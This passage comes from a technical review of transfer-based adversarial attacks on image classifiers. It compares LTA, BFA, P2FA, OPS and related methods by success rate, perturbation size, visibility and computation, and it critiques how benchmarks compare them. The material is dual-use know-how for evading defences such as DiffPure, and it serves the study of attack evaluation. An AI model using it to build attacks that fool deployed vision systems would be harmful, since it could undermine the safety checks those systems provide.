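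LTA, the attack that Shaar and colleagues propose, beat all of these methods on average. It encodes the image with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adjusts the compressed code instead of the pixels so that the decoded image raises the surrogate's output loss. Its success rate on the other eight models averaged 88.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 98% with VGG-16. Its perturbations are mostly broad, smooth changes, and it succeeded on 63.9% of the images against DiffPure with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

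LTA didn't work under the same limits, however. The feature attacks stay within the pixel budget, while LTA pays only a penalty for exceeding it. Its images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, a measure that falls as the change to the image grows. If every colour value moved by the full 16, the ratio would be

20 · log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.0 decibels.

A ratio of 22.26 corresponds to a typical change of about 20, so many LTA images must exceed the nominal limit. Even without an attack, encoding and decoding the image gives a ratio of 25.98, or a typical change of about 13. LTA's lead over BFA and P2FA therefore comes partly from larger changes to the image.

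### Equal budgets do not mean equal visibility or equal cost

Attacks that keep to the same pixel limit can still differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues evaluated 23 attacks and nine defences on 5,000 images, and measured visibility in five ways besides the usual pixel limits. They also point to evidence that, among attacks with the same limit, those with larger overall perturbations transfer better. An attack can therefore gain some of its advantage by using more of the allowed change on more pixels.

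Shaar and colleagues ran a user study with eight participants and 50 images per method. Participants judged clean images to be unmodified 91.5% of the time, GI-FGSM images 19.2% and P2FA images 11.5%. The study is too small to show that P2FA is more visible than GI-FGSM, but it suggests that people who are looking for changes often notice perturbations with a budget of 16.

The file format can also matter. Some experiments test adversarial images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, since an attacker would normally have to do the same.

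The amount of computation is harder to equalise. Ten steps of MI-FGSM need ten gradients. ILA needs 20 if both of its runs have ten steps. ILPD needs ten, plus extra forward passes for the clean features. FIA and NAA normally compute 30 gradients for their weights before the ten steps begin. Each of these 30 takes less computation than a full gradient because it goes back only as far as the chosen layer. The ten steps also take less because they skip the layers above it. LTA averages four gradients in each of 150 steps, or 600 in total, and each one also passes through the autoencoder.

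TA-Bench shows how much such differences can distort a comparison. VT, an attack on the output loss, corrects each gradient with others sampled nearby and computes 20 gradients per step. Li and colleagues gave a plain baseline the same kind of noise and the same number of gradients, and it transferred better than VT. They got the same result with two other attacks, IR and TAIG. In all three cases, averaging over altered images seems to have improved transfer more than the idea behind the method did. FIA, NAA and BFA haven't been compared with such a baseline.

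The same caution applies to comparing feature objectives with other kinds of attack. The table shows some of the highest averages in the 2026 benchmark, this time with the surrogate included in the averages.

| Approach | Attack | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| New objective | BFA | 71.1% |
| Trained perturbation generator | LTP | 75.1% |
| Better gradient rule | MEF | 77.5% |
| Modified surrogate | DRA | 86.4% |
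| Changes to the input | OPS | 91.2% |

MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly, and OPS combines many transformations with random noise. OPS beats BFA on every standard victim and every defence, with 90.6% against 52.7% on ViT and 88.9% against 26.0% on DiffPure. DEM, a much simpler attack that averages gradients over several randomly resized and padded copies of the image, comes close to BFA, with 93.1% on VGG-16 and 48.2% on ViT.

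Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories may mislead, because the approaches can be combined. An attacker could, for example, use OPS's transformations with BFA's objective. The benchmark doesn't test such combinations, so it can't show whether a feature objective would improve OPS. The overall ranking is still useful for someone who wants the hardest test of a model, provided that it also accounts for computation. OPS and MEF sample gradients at several altered images in each step, DRA has to fine-tune the surrogate, and LTP has to train a generator. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that future papers report this overhead, but their own tables compare attacks only by success rate.
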